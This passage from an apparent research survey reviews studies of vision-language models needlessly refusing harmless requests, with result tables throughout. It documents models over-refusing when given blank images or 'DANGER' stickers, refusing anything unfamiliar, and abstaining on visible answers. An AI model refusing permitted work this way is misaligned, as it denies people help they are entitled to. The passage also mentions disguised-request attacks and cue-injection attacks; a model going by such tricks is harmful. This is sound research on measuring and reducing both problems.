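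Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SafeCoT*, kept the refusal but taught VLMs to state a reason first. They combined 2,030 harmful examples, mostly from MM-SafetyBench, with an equal number of ordinary image requests, and used nine tenths of the data for training. They compared three kinds of answer to the harmful requests:

- Bare refusal: a stock phrase alone.
- Fixed reason: a ready-made sentence naming the category of harm, such as violence, followed by the stock phrase. The sentence does not mention the particular image or question.
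- Written reason: an explanation by Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, which received the image, the request and the category of harm, followed by the stock phrase.

The models were tested on MSSBench, which pairs each of 300 innocuous questions with two images, one that makes the question safe to answer and one that makes it unsafe. In an invented example, a question about practising a golf swing would be safe to answer with a photograph of an open field but unsafe with one of a crowded room. A model cannot do well on both the safe and unsafe cases by reading the question alone.

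| Training of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | Unsafe refused, keywords | Unsafe refused, judge | Harmless refused, keywords | Harmless refused, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety tuning | 4.3% | 12.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Bare refusal | 100% | 99.7% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Fixed reason | 60.7% | 51.7% | 44.0% | 33.0% |
| Written reason | 35.0% | 66.3% | 9.3% | 25.5% |

*MSSBench results reported by Ma and colleagues. The judge figures average the probabilities given by a judge model.*

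The model trained on bare refusals refused every request in MSSBench but answered 98.4% of ordinary requests from the dataset used in its training. It had apparently learned to tell its two data sources apart and to refuse anything unfamiliar. It would have looked almost perfect if tested only on more examples from those sources.

The reasons barely affected the ASR, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and all three versions refused at least 97% of the held-out requests from MM-SafetyBench. The bare apology did much less damage in Wang and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because VLGuard includes harmless questions about the same pictures as its harmful ones. SafeCoT's harmless examples came from a different collection from its harmful ones, so a model could avoid mistakes in training just by recognising which collection an example came from.

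The fixed reasons are surprisingly successful, given that they contain nothing about the image. But the model has to choose a category of harm to produce one, which may make it less likely to refuse when no category fits.

More training examples did not help. Training with 100 harmful examples instead of 2,030, and with fixed reasons, cut Llama's refusals of harmless MSSBench requests from 33.0% to 8.8% by the judge's count, but cut its refusals of unsafe ones only from 51.7% to 46.2%. The model seems to have learned more about the peculiarities of the larger set than about harm.

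### Reasoning across two images

In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) changed the requests as well as the answers. Their Multi-Image Safety dataset (MIS) pairs an instruction with two pictures whose combination suggests harm. For example, a camera and a bedroom are each innocent but together can suggest secret filming. A larger VLM, InternVL2.5-78B, wrote the target answers, which identify what is in both pictures, explain the risk and then give a safe response. The training set has 4,000 of these examples and 500 ordinary ones.

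They also had the larger model rewrite VLGuard's 2,000 refusals to add reasons, while keeping the requests and images unchanged, to separate the effect of the answers from that of the images.

| Training of InternVL2.5-8B | FigStep ASR | MSSBench, unsafe handled correctly | MSSBench, harmless handled wrongly | MOSSBench, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety tuning | 38.8% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 5.7% |
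| Text-only safety data | 30.6% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 26.7% |
| VLGuard | 0.0% | 60.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| VLGuard with reasoned refusals | 0.6% | 35.4% | 11.7% | not reported |
| MIS | 0.6% | 40.0% | 12.3% | 20.3% |

*Results reported by Ding and colleagues. On MSSBench, a warning counts as a correct response to an unsafe request.*

Rewriting the refusals accounts for most of the difference between VLGuard and MIS on MSSBench. The two-image examples contribute a little more. They raise the share of unsafe requests handled correctly by five points, with almost the same loss of accuracy on harmless requests as rewriting alone.

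MIS's 67-point advantage over VLGuard on MOSSBench would probably be smaller against the standard VLGuard recipe from Zong and colleagues, which includes 5,000 ordinary examples. Ding and colleagues' training details list VLGuard's own 1,000 harmless examples but not those 5,000. In Long and colleagues' experiment, ordinary data nearly halved a VLGuard-tuned LLaVA's refusals on the same test.

MIS needs very little ordinary data to protect a model's other abilities. InternVL2.5-8B averaged 60.5% on five general tests both before training and after training on MIS with no ordinary data. Starting the reasoned answers with "I'm sorry" lowered the average from 61.3% to 59.9%, a small change in the direction expected from the text-only experiments.

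The tuned model also answered only 0.2% of the requests in the harder part of the MIS test, down from 84.5% before tuning. But every request in the test is harmful, so a model that treated any similar instruction about two pictures as dangerous would score just as well. The tuned model does not treat every question with multiple pictures as dangerous, since its accuracy on MuirBench, a general test with several images per question, rose from 51.4% to 54.2%. A fairer test would include harmless instructions in the same style as the harmful ones.

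### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

Adding ordinary data is the simplest way to reduce over-prudence, but it also makes the model less safe. The HoliSafe study (CVPR Findings 2026) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, together with a small added network that classifies harmful images, on the HoliSafe dataset's 10,215 safety examples and varying numbers of ordinary examples.

| Ordinary examples added | Average ASR | Harmless requests refused |
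|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4% | 1.0% |
| 5,000 | 14.1% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| 15,000 | 19.2% | 0.1% |

Each addition of ordinary data reduced refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, as a threshold shift would. On the bell-curve calculation, the two kinds of request were about 3.6 standard deviations apart with either no ordinary data or 5,000 examples, and 4.0 apart with 15,000. The ordinary data mostly made the model more willing to answer. The model rarely refused harmless requests with any amount of ordinary data, perhaps because HoliSafe's test resembles its training examples.

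A more targeted approach adds harmless requests to the training data that share the suspicious features of harmful ones. DeShortcut-Align (September 2026), Liu and colleagues' method for text-only reasoning models, uses the words that most affect the probability of refusal. GPT-4o writes a harmless request containing those words, for instance about a security audit, and DeepSeek-R1 writes a helpful answer. A model that refuses every request containing "exploit" will then get some of its training examples wrong.

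Examples built around the chosen words reduced the 7B model's needless refusals more than examples built around random words did, and they weakened its safety less. The ASR rose from 9.8% to 14.1% with the chosen words and to 19.8% with the random ones. A threshold shift could explain the whole effect of the random words, since it would have brought refusals of harmless requests down to about 32%, and they fell only to 35.3%. With the chosen words, a shift would have left refusals at about 40%, but they fell to 28.0%, so those examples seem to have also improved the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

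DeShortcut-Align also addresses a shortcut based on format. Chat models receive each message inside a template of fixed markers, and a model can come to rely on these markers when it refuses. After ordinary safety fine-tuning, the 7B model gave safe responses to 99.0% of the attacks in a test called StrongReject, but only to 77.7% when the markers were missing. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues train on each example twice, the second time blocking the model's attention to the markers:

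L = L(y | x) + α · L(y | x′)

Here y is the target answer, x is the normal input, x′ is the same input with the markers blocked, and α sets the weight of the second term. With both parts of the method, the model gave safe responses to 96.5% of the attacks even without the markers. The part that blocks the markers did not reduce over-prudence. The model refused 33.7% of harmless requests with both parts and 28.0% with the word-based examples alone.

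DeShortcut-Align had larger effects in reinforcement learning, but these are harder to attribute to the model getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. For the 7B model, refusals of harmless requests fell from 74.3% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 31.0% with DeShortcut-Align, while the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0.1% to 2.9%. A shift in the refusal threshold could have produced a similar result, with about 28% of harmless requests refused. This estimate is sensitive to small errors because the ASR is so close to zero, but the results for Qwen3-4B are similar, with 18.7% of harmless requests refused and about 18% expected from a threshold shift.

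Shayegani and colleagues (October 2026) trained VLMs on harmless examples that the model had answered itself. Their main mixture for Qwen3-VL-8B has only 120 refusals, with 1,400 harmless requests on sensitive subjects and 1,548 ordinary requests to locate objects. One kind of harmless example starts from a question that invites stereotyping, such as which of two people is the researcher, and adds a sentence stating each person's job. The example stays in the training set only if the untuned model answers it correctly and without refusing. Training on these answers helps preserve what the model already does well.

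Without these examples, the tuned model refused 91.3% of MOSSBench's harmless requests, compared with 24.7% when tuned on the full mixture.

On requests similar to the training data, the improvement was large. Refusals of harmful requests to mark something in a picture rose from 9.7% to 96.5%, while refusals of similar harmless requests rose only from 1.0% to 3.7%. If training had only lowered the model's threshold for refusing, the model would have refused about 78% of the harmless requests. The model already refused 78.0% of the same harmful requests when they were phrased as questions, so training may have extended an existing ability to recognise harm to a new kind of output, which would still be a gain in telling harmful from harmless requests of this kind.

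### Better discrimination or a milder shift

A method that makes a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones should also do so on requests unlike its training data. For five of the tuned VLMs, the published figures allow the same rough comparison with a threshold shift in the untuned model.

| Model and training | Test | Harmful handled correctly | Harmless errors expected from a shift alone | Harmless errors observed |
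|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B, VLGuard with reasoned refusals | MSSBench | 35.4% | 11% | 11.7% |
| InternVL2.5-8B, MIS | MSSBench | 40.0% | 14% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, written reasons | MSSBench | 35.0% | 8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, grounding safety | MOSSBench | 85.2% | 27% | 24.7% |
| VisionReasoner-7B, grounding safety | MOSSBench | 80.3% | 14% | 13.0% |

*Observed rates from Ding and colleagues, Ma and colleagues (keyword counts) and Shayegani and colleagues. An error on a harmless request is usually a refusal.*

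All five models made about as many errors on harmless requests as a threshold shift would produce. The estimates for InternVL2.5-8B are especially rough, because the untuned model mishandled only one of the 300 harmless requests. If it had mishandled two, the expected error rate would have been 20% instead of 14%, and MIS would look like a modest improvement.

The comparison does favour training on better answers over stock apologies. After training on VLGuard's original refusals, InternVL2.5-8B mishandled 36.7% of harmless requests, where a shift towards refusal alone would have predicted 28%. Training on Ma and colleagues' bare refusals eliminated the ability to tell harmful from harmless requests on MSSBench. In these VLMs, good answers seem to have done more to preserve the models' existing judgement than to improve it.

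A system prompt is a useful check on the grounding result because it changes no weights. Shayegani and colleagues instructed the untuned Qwen3-VL-8B not to help with dangerous or unethical requests, and it refused 85.2% of MOSSBench's harmful requests and 27.7% of its harmless ones. The fine-tuned model refused the same share of the harmful requests and 24.7% of the harmless ones, nine fewer out of 300. On this test, fine-tuning hardly improved on one general instruction, although the instruction was far less effective against harmful requests to mark something in a picture.

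### Reasoning models and rewards for correct judgements

There is better evidence that models that reason before answering can learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Ding and colleagues repeated their VLGuard experiment with MiMo-VL-7B-RL, adding a written thought process to each training answer. With reasoned refusals, the model handled 28.7% of unsafe MSSBench requests correctly, up from 19.7%, and its errors on harmless requests fell from 4.0% to 2.3%. A shift in the model's threshold for refusing cannot improve both rates. VLGuard's original refusals gave a similar result on unsafe requests, 30.3%, but raised errors on harmless ones to 21.3%. However, the improvement on harmless requests is only five fewer errors in 300 requests, and it comes from a single model.

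Rong and colleagues went further by rewarding the judgement itself. GPT-5 labelled the image, the text and their combination in each example as safe or unsafe, and they discarded uncertain cases. During training, the model writes its own three labels, then refuses or answers. The reward for each attempt is

R = F · (0.5 · T + 0.5 · B)

F is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise. T, the score for the labels, is 0 if the combined label is wrong. If that label is right, T is 0.5 plus 0.25 for each of the other two labels that is right. B is 1 only if the combined label is right and the model acts correctly, by refusing an unsafe request or answering a safe one.

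On a harmless request, the model scores 1 if it labels everything correctly and answers, 0.5 if it labels everything correctly but refuses, and 0 if it calls the combination unsafe. It makes eight attempts at each request, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If six attempts wrongly refuse and score 0, while two answer and score 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each good attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each bad one about −0.6. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the model imitates fixed answers and gets no feedback on its own mistaken refusals.

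| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Average safety score, three harmful tests | Safety score, SIUO | MOSSBench, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further tuning | 89.3 | 86.5 | 21.0% |
| VLGuard | 97.0 | 90.5 | 95.0% |
| Think-in-Safety | 97.7 | 88.8 | 64.0% |
| SafeGRPO | 99.0 | 94.3 | 20.0% |

*Results reported by Rong and colleagues. A judge model scored safety, and higher is better. SIUO combines harmless text and images that are risky together.*

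Think-in-Safety uses supervised fine-tuning on answers that reason about safety, and it still led the model to refuse 64% of the harmless requests. Including reasoning in the target answers was therefore not enough to prevent over-prudence in this model. Results were similar for the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, whose refusal rate fell from 27.0% to 24.3% after SafeGRPO but rose to 68.7% after Think-in-Safety. SafeGRPO drew most of its requests from VLGuard and SPA-VL, so the requests in those datasets do not by themselves make over-prudence inevitable. But SafeGRPO changed both the labels and the training method, so the result does not show how much ordinary fine-tuning would improve with better labels alone.

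The VLGuard result overstates the contrast, because that training also damaged the model in other ways. The model's accuracy on ScienceQA fell from 91.9% to 5.6%, and Rong and colleagues say that it often didn't follow the required answer format. VLGuard's answers contain no thought process, so they are a poor fit for a model trained to produce one. When Ding and colleagues added thought processes to the same dataset for MiMo-VL, training on it did much less harm.

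SafeGRPO's own results are stronger evidence. Safety scores rose on every test while refusals of harmless requests stayed about the same, as we would expect if the model had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. However, safety and refusals were measured on different tests, and Rong and colleagues do not report how the model handled MOSSBench's harmful requests, which would show whether it had become better at separating requests that look alike.

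## Do refusals depend on what the image shows?

An image should affect a VLM's refusals only when it changes what the request means. Several recent models also react to images unrelated to the request. In August 2026, Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested this by attaching the same blank white image to harmless requests on sensitive subjects (*The Uncontrolled Variable*, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of the requests without the image and 63% with it.

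Other studies changed whether models refused by drawing circles on a picture or adding a warning sticker, without altering the scene. Most of this work tested finished models, so it shows that irrelevant image features can affect refusals, but not that safety fine-tuning causes this.

### The same blank image on every request

Zhang and colleagues wrote each request out in full as text and sent it once alone and once with a blank image. The image was the same for every request, so it could not carry information about any one of them. They used three harmless sets of 100 requests each: ordinary instructions, "borderline" requests that sound toxic, and requests on the same topics as a set of harmful ones. A judge model counted the refusals.

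| Harmless requests refused, without → with the blank image | Ordinary | Borderline | Same topics as harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 3% → 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 4% → 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 11% → 18% |

*Results reported by Zhang and colleagues.*

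They describe the effect as a threshold shift, which explains why ordinary instructions were mostly unaffected. Suppose the image raises b by 2 in the formula h(x) + b. The chance of refusal then rises from 18% to 62% for a borderline request with log-odds of −1.5, but stays well below 1% for an ordinary request with log-odds of −8.

The borderline requests in the table cover only deception and harassment, because the researchers took the first 100 from a file sorted by topic. They later repeated the test on the three affected models with 300 requests from ten topics, including privacy, self-harm and violence. The average rise was slightly larger, at 52 points for Claude, 36 for GPT-4o mini and 35 for Flash-Lite.

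Differences in how the judge model scores answers with and without images probably don't explain the full rises. Scoring the same answers with a second judge from another company gave rises of 57, 34 and 35 points. In a related set of answers labelled by people, the first judge overcounted refusals by 4 points for text requests and 8 points for requests with images. The gap between those two overcounts is uncertain, but even the top of its range, about 16 points, is well below the measured rises.

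### Colour, size and written text

This behavior can reasonably be defended. If people attach images more often when they are trying to misuse a model, an attachment is weak evidence of risk. Zhang and colleagues could not measure how often that happens. They argue instead that a model using attachments as evidence should react equally to all images unrelated to the request, and they tested this by comparing the effects of such images.

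The image's effect differed by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate on the borderline requests was 22 percentage points higher with a black image than with a white one of the same size. For Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, size mattered more than colour. Enlarging a white square from 256 to 1,536 pixels a side raised its refusal rate by 16 percentage points in one comparison, and refusals also rose with size for grey and black squares.

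Larger images take up more tokens, so Qwen3-VL might refuse more often just because its input is longer. To test this, the researchers padded the requests with harmless filler text instead of adding an image. With about 2,300 tokens of filler, the model refused 54% of the requests, the same as with no padding. With an image of about the same token length, it refused 86%.

Drawings and typed text had an even larger effect than blank images on some models. The researchers used three line drawings and three typed captions, all unrelated to the requests. One caption described a mountain landscape.

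| Borderline harmless requests refused | Blank image | Three drawings | Blank, caption-sized image | Three typed captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% | 67–74% | 50% | 70–76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 34% | 54–63% | 38% | 57–71% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46% | 37–39% | 43% | 43–46% |

*Results reported by Zhang and colleagues. Each blank image is the same size as the images in the column to its right.*

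The captions are the weakest evidence that refusals depend on an arbitrary cue. Attackers often hide harmful requests in typed text within images, as FigStep does, so caution about images containing writing could be partly justified. Refusals prompted by a black square are much harder to explain this way.

Typed text in an image does not increase refusals in every model. In one test, the open model Gemma 3 12B refused 5% of the borderline requests without an image, 12% with a blank image and 9% with an image of the same size containing a typed caption. The test by Ren and colleagues cannot isolate the effect of typed text because all of its images contain some.

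The blank-image tests did not include natural photographs, which are what most people attach, and in ordinary use the question is usually about the picture. The results may therefore overstate or understate how often attaching a photograph leads to a needless refusal.

### Telling the model to ignore the image

Zhang and colleagues told the models that the attached image was a placeholder with no information about the request and that they should disregard it. This instruction removed only about a quarter of the effect. Claude's refusal rate fell from 64% to 52%, GPT-4o mini's from 43% to 36%, and Flash-Lite's from 34% to 28%, all still far above their rates without an image.

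Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had ignored the blank image, refused 47% of the requests once it also received the instruction. The researchers then removed the image and tried different instructions:

| Instruction to Gemini 2.5 Flash, no image attached | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Respond to the text of the request | 24% |
| The same, and disregard any attached file | 40% |
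| The same, with "image" in place of "file" | 39% |

*Results reported by Zhang and colleagues, with the instructions paraphrased.*

Merely mentioning an attachment made this model more likely to refuse. The paper presents this as another form of the attachment effect, but the model may have reacted to the oddness of being told to disregard a file that does not exist.

Qwen3-VL-8B refused much more often when the request came with an image, whether or not the text mentioned one. It refused 51% of the requests with neither an image nor a mention of one, 59% with only the mention, 81% with only the image and 79% with both.

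### Which models react to a blank image

Companies that host models sometimes add their own filters, which could be stricter about requests with images. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran seven open models on their own machines, without any filter.

| Open model | Borderline harmless requests refused, without → with the blank image | Harmful requests completed, without → with the blank image |
|---|---|---|
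| Qwen2-VL-7B | 72% → 80% | 2% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37% → 38% | 4% → 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54% → 82% | 2% → 1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 48% → 55% | 5% → 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4% → 13% | not reported |
| Pixtral 12B | 4% → 2% | 48% → 81% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10% → 2% | 37% → 76% |

*Results reported by Zhang and colleagues.*

Only Qwen3-VL-8B showed a clear rise in needless refusals. The researchers chose it for further study because it had the largest effect in a first scan. Selecting a result this way can exaggerate it, but two repeats gave rises of 28 and 29 points, compared with 32 in the scan. The model's behavior shows that the effect can occur without a hosting company's filter. A filter could still contribute to the results for Claude, GPT-4o mini and Gemini, which the researchers accessed only through hosted services they could not inspect.

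The effect appeared only in the newest of the three Qwen models, which are successive generations of one family. The oldest already refused 72% of the requests without an image, so its refusal rate had less room to rise, but this does not explain why Qwen2.5-VL showed no effect. The cause must be something that changed between Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. It could be safety training, but the image encoder and the general training data also changed.

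The blank image had the opposite effect on Pixtral and LLaVA-1.5, making them much more likely to help with harmful requests. Liu, Shang and colleagues had earlier found that a blank picture greatly increased LLaVA-1.5's unsafe answers. The compliance bias that Wang and colleagues describe therefore fits LLaVA-1.5, but not Qwen3-VL or the three affected commercial models, which refuse more often when given an image.

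### What the extra refusals prevent

The blank image also stopped some harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues measured this on harmful requests from the same benchmark as the borderline ones.

| Model | Rise in refusals of borderline harmless requests | Harmful requests completed, without → with the blank image | Harmful completions prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 points | 18% → 0% | 18 points |
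| GPT-4o mini | 34 points | 6% → 1% | 5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23 points | 11% → 5% | 6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3 points | 14% → 13% | 1 point |

*Results reported by Zhang and colleagues.*

Preventing fewer harmful answers does not mean fewer needless refusals. Claude has the lowest ratio, with almost three needless refusals for each harmful answer prevented, while GPT-4o mini has nearly seven. Qwen3-VL-8B completed only 2% of the harmful requests without an image, so there were almost no harmful answers to prevent, yet its refusals of harmless requests still rose by 29 points in the same test.

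When the researchers disguised harmful requests to get more of them past Qwen3-VL, the blank image lowered the attack success rate for some disguises and probably raised it for one. The rate fell from 52% to 40% for requests written in the language of set theory and rose from 63% to 73% for requests written as computer code, although that rise could be due to chance.

To weigh the two, they use the same kind of break-even calculation as the one applied earlier to VLGuard, where k is how many times worse a harmful answer must be than a needless refusal:

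k = ((1 − p) / p) × (benign cost / harm prevented)

For Claude, if the share of harmful requests p is 1%, k is (0.99 / 0.01) × (51 / 18), or about 280.

This figure is too high for normal traffic because it treats every harmless request as borderline, and Claude's refusals of ordinary instructions did not rise. If 5% of harmless requests were borderline, refusals of harmless requests would rise by an average of 0.05 × 51, or 2.55 points, and k would fall to about 14. The added refusals would still affect people with legitimate questions about subjects such as self-harm or privacy.

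### Circles and stickers in an unchanged scene

A blank image has no content to judge, so these experiments cannot show how irrelevant cues affect refusals when a real hazard is present. Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem (2026), in *SAVeS*, studied this with instructions for household robots. Their dataset pairs each of 60 instructions with two generated images, one of a scene where the instruction is safe and one where it is dangerous. For example, putting the items on the counter into a jar is safe if the items are sweets but dangerous if they are detergent pods and the jar is labelled for children.

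A judge model, GPT-5, compared each answer with the actual hazard. Three of the measures are:

- Behavioral refusal accuracy: the share of dangerous scenes in which the model refuses or names any risk, even the wrong one.
- Grounded safety accuracy: the share of dangerous scenes in which it names the actual hazard.
- False refusal rate: the share of safe scenes in which it refuses or names a risk.

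The last measure is broader than an ordinary benign refusal rate because a plan with an unnecessary warning also counts as a refusal. The standard prompt also includes a request to check for risks first, which probably makes false refusals more common than in normal use.

Adding a sticker with the word "DANGER" to the pictures had a very large effect:

| Model and picture | Dangerous scenes refused | Actual hazard named | Safe scenes refused |
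|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, original | 65.0% | 51.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, "SAFE" sticker | 58.3% | 45.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, "DANGER" sticker | 98.3% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, original | 86.7% | 78.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, "SAFE" sticker | 85.0% | 73.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, "DANGER" sticker | 100% | 85.0% | 91.7% |

*Results reported by Hinojosa and colleagues.*

The warning helped both models find real hazards but also led them to refuse most of the safe scenes. Whether this counts as a shortcut is debatable, because warning labels usually mark dangerous things, and a household robot that ignored one would be worse than one that stopped to ask. The "SAFE" sticker is more worrying because anyone could add one to a dangerous scene, but it lowered correct refusals by only a few points.

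Coloured circles are a better test because a circle drawn on an image gives little information about whether the scene is dangerous. Hinojosa and colleagues drew circles around objects in 67 pairs of simulated scenes from MSSBench and told Qwen3-VL-8B to look for a circle of the colour they had used. With red circles, the model refused 73.1% of the dangerous scenes and 38.8% of the safe ones. With white circles, these rates were 41.8% and 14.9%. They conclude that the model associates red with danger.

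However, the wording of the prompt accounts for much of the difference. When the circles were red but the prompt did not name a colour, the model refused 46.3% of the dangerous scenes and 17.9% of the safe ones, close to its rates with white circles. The paper also gives two false refusal rates for what seems to be the same test with red circles, 38.8% in one table and 16.4% in another. On the 60 generated scenes, the model refused 33.3% of the safe ones with red circles and 20.0% with white, a difference of eight scenes. Colour may have an effect, but these results do not establish its size.

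Placing the circles on the wrong objects had a much clearer effect. An automated attack covered the object that mattered with a white circle and drew red circles around unrelated background objects. Qwen3-VL-8B then refused 83.6% of the dangerous MSSBench scenes and 80.6% of the safe ones, up from 34.3% and 14.9% without circles. It did not name the hazard in any of the dangerous scenes. Counting only refusals of dangerous requests would make this look like a large improvement in safety.

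Newer commercial models also react to circles, which helped GPT-5 find hazards but mostly made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more cautious. With red circles and a prompt to look at them, GPT-5 named the actual hazard in 70.1% of the dangerous MSSBench scenes, up from 44.8%, though its false refusals also rose from 10.4% to 17.9%. Claude's recognition of hazards hardly improved, from 9.0% to 10.4%, while its false refusals rose from 20.9% to 49.3%.

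When the images had no circles, GPT-5 refused 10.4% of the safe simulated scenes and 50.0% of the safe generated ones. Image style may not explain this difference, because the two sets also differ in their instructions and in how close the safe scenes are to being dangerous. A fair test of style would show the same scene as a photograph, a simulation and a generated picture.

### Declining to answer questions about visible things

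A model may also decline to answer when the answer is clearly visible in the image. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked three open models ordinary questions about photographs, then asked them again with an instruction to be "safe and cautious" and to abstain unless the evidence was clearly visible. Qwen3-VL-8B answered every question without the instruction, but with it abstained on 32% of the questions in VQA-v2, a general test, and 56% in POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture.

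The count of abstentions on POPE is probably too high, because they were identified by keywords that included "not visible". In one printed example, Qwen3-VL was asked whether there is a car in the image. It first answered "No" and then, with the cautious instruction, "Not visible", which means much the same thing.

To find out whether the models still had the answers, Gupta and Chakraborty estimated a refusal direction inside each model. They took the average hidden state when the model abstained and subtracted the average when it answered. Calling the result r, they then changed the hidden state h during new answers to

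h′ = h − αr

where α sets the strength of the change. This made the models abstain less, but how many of the recovered answers were right depended on the test:

| Qwen3-VL-8B with the cautious instruction | Abstained, before → after the change | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-v2 | 32% → 9% | 63% → 81% | 5% → 10% |
| GQA (questions about objects and their relations) | 28% → 5% | 53% → 63% | 19% → 32% |
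| POPE | 56% → 1% | 41% → 68% | 3% → 33% |

*Results reported by Gupta and Chakraborty, rounded in the original.*

On VQA-v2, most of the recovered answers were correct, so the model had often declined to answer when it could see the answer. On POPE, correct answers rose by 27 points and wrong ones by 30. POPE's questions are yes-or-no, so the recovered answers were no more accurate than guesses. The cautious instruction seems to have held back both correct and wrong answers.

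The request for clear evidence may have contributed more to the refusals than the word "safe", although the title emphasizes safety. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) tested these two kinds of instruction separately on three open VLMs, using questions that could not be answered from the image. Telling the models to refuse when the image lacked evidence raised refusals by 19 to 45 points, while telling them to refuse only harmful requests changed refusals by between −2 and 13 points. Both studies changed instructions at the time of use, so they show how easily instructions can make a model refuse, not how safety fine-tuning affected it.

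### Images and the direction of refusal inside a model

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, found a possible internal cause of the effect of blank images. They calculated a refusal direction from text alone, as the difference between a model's average hidden states for harmful requests it refused and harmless requests it accepted. Then they measured how far images moved the hidden state along this direction.

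In Gemma 3 4B, safe and unsafe images both moved the state strongly towards refusal, and by similar amounts, so the presence of an image mattered more than what it showed. The direction also separated safe from unsafe images poorly in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL 3.5 8B.

The researchers largely removed this common effect by giving each model randomly coloured images, averaging the resulting hidden states and subtracting that average from the state for a real picture. The states for unsafe images then lay towards refusal and those for safe images towards acceptance. The models had therefore kept information about what the picture showed, but a larger signal common to all images had obscured it.

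The signal greatly changed the results when the researchers tried to strengthen refusals by pushing hidden states further along the direction. Without the correction, Molmo2 8B refused to caption 99.2% of safe images and 97.1% of unsafe ones. With it, the model refused 7.3% of safe images and 68.1% of unsafe ones.

But the models almost never refused safe images before this intervention (0.1% for both Gemma 3 and Molmo2), so an internal shift towards refusal is not enough to cause a refusal when the request is only for a caption. It might be enough when the request is borderline, which would fit the blank-image results. However, the two effects do not match well across models. Gemma 3 had the clearest internal shift, while a larger Gemma 3 model showed only a small rise in refusals with a blank image. Measuring both effects in the same model would show whether they are connected.

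Images can also make a model less likely to refuse, as Zou and colleagues found for LLaVA-1.5. This is consistent with the harmful answers that model gives when shown blank images. Since images may have opposite effects on different models, a correction designed for one could make another worse.

### Tracing the cue to safety fine-tuning

Safety fine-tuning could plausibly teach a model to react to images. Every refusal in VLGuard comes with an image, and simple pixel statistics almost perfectly separate its safe images from its unsafe ones. But when Wang and colleagues replaced VLGuard's images with unrelated ones, the results barely changed for most of the models they trained. Those models didn't need particular images in training, but every refusal still came with an image, so they could still have learned to react to the presence of one.

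The developers of the commercial models in the blank-image tests have not described the models' training in enough detail for anyone to check it. The open models differ from one another in many ways besides safety data. Researchers would have to control the training themselves to find the cause.

Researchers could make three copies of one VLM that has had little safety training. They would train the first on refusals that always come with an image, mixed with harmless requests, some with images and some in text alone. They would train the second on the same requests and answers, but attach images equally often to refusals and to normal answers. The third would get the same amount of further training with no refusals. They would test each copy before and after training on the same borderline requests, with and without a blank image.

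The comparison should use log-odds instead of percentage points. Suppose an image adds 1 to the log-odds of refusal in every model. If a model refuses 2% of requests without an image, it will refuse about 5% with one. If training makes the model more cautious in general, so that it refuses 30% without an image, the same effect takes it to 54%. The gap would grow from 3 points to 24 although the model had learned nothing new about images. With L for the log-odds of refusal, the quantity to measure is

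D = (L with image − L without image) after training − (L with image − L without image) before training

If D were clearly positive in the first copy and near zero in the other two, this would show that the model had learned from the link between images and refusals in the training data to react to an attachment. If D were similar in all three copies, the cause would lie elsewhere in the training.

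An even stricter test would use coloured borders. Researchers could put a blue border around most training images paired with refusals and a yellow one around most of the others, then swap the colours for a second model. If each model refused borderline requests more often when the image had its own "refusal" colour, existing associations, such as red with danger, could not explain the result.

The judge would also need to record the reason given for each refusal and whether the answer still attempts the question. Suresh and colleagues compared models before and after several kinds of training to make them decline unanswerable questions. Training increased refusals more than instructions alone did, but some answers used the language of refusal and still attempted the question. They therefore labelled whether each refusal cited missing evidence, safety or no clear reason, and marked the mixed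 answers separately. The same labels would show whether a model trained on safety data, when it refuses a request with a blank image, claims to see a danger or says it cannot see anything useful.

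## Can the datasets and benchmarks tell understanding from a shortcut?

A model can pass many VLM safety tests without combining the image with the request, because one of them alone reveals the right answer. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on text alone. On older benchmarks, it gave safe answers about as often as versions trained with images, but on a new benchmark whose text does not mention the danger in the picture, it did so for only 14% of requests, compared with 21% to 35% for the other versions.

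Two audits from November 2026 found similar giveaways in newer benchmarks, including one as trivial as image size in pixels. A giveaway makes a test score hard to interpret, but it does not prove that any model relied on it.

### Requests that give away the picture

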